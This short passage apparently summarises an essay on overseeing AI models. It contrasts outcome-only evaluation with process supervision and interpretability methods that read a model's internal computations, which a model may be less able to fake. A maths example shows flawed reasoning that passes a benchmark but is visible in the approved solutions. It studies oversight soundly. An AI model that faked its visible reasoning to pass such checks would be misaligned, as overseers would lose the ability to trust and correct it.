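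Natural selection acts only on organisms' behavior and its results, but developers can also look at how a model works. The essay places process supervision on a spectrum with methods that read a model's internal computations, which the model may have little deliberate control over and so may be less able to fake. These methods are still unreliable, but reading a model's ordinary reasoning already helps. When a developer chooses between two overseer prompts for maths, the benchmark would show only that one model reached the answer 12 more often. A developer who read the approved solutions would also find the sentence about two days in a day.
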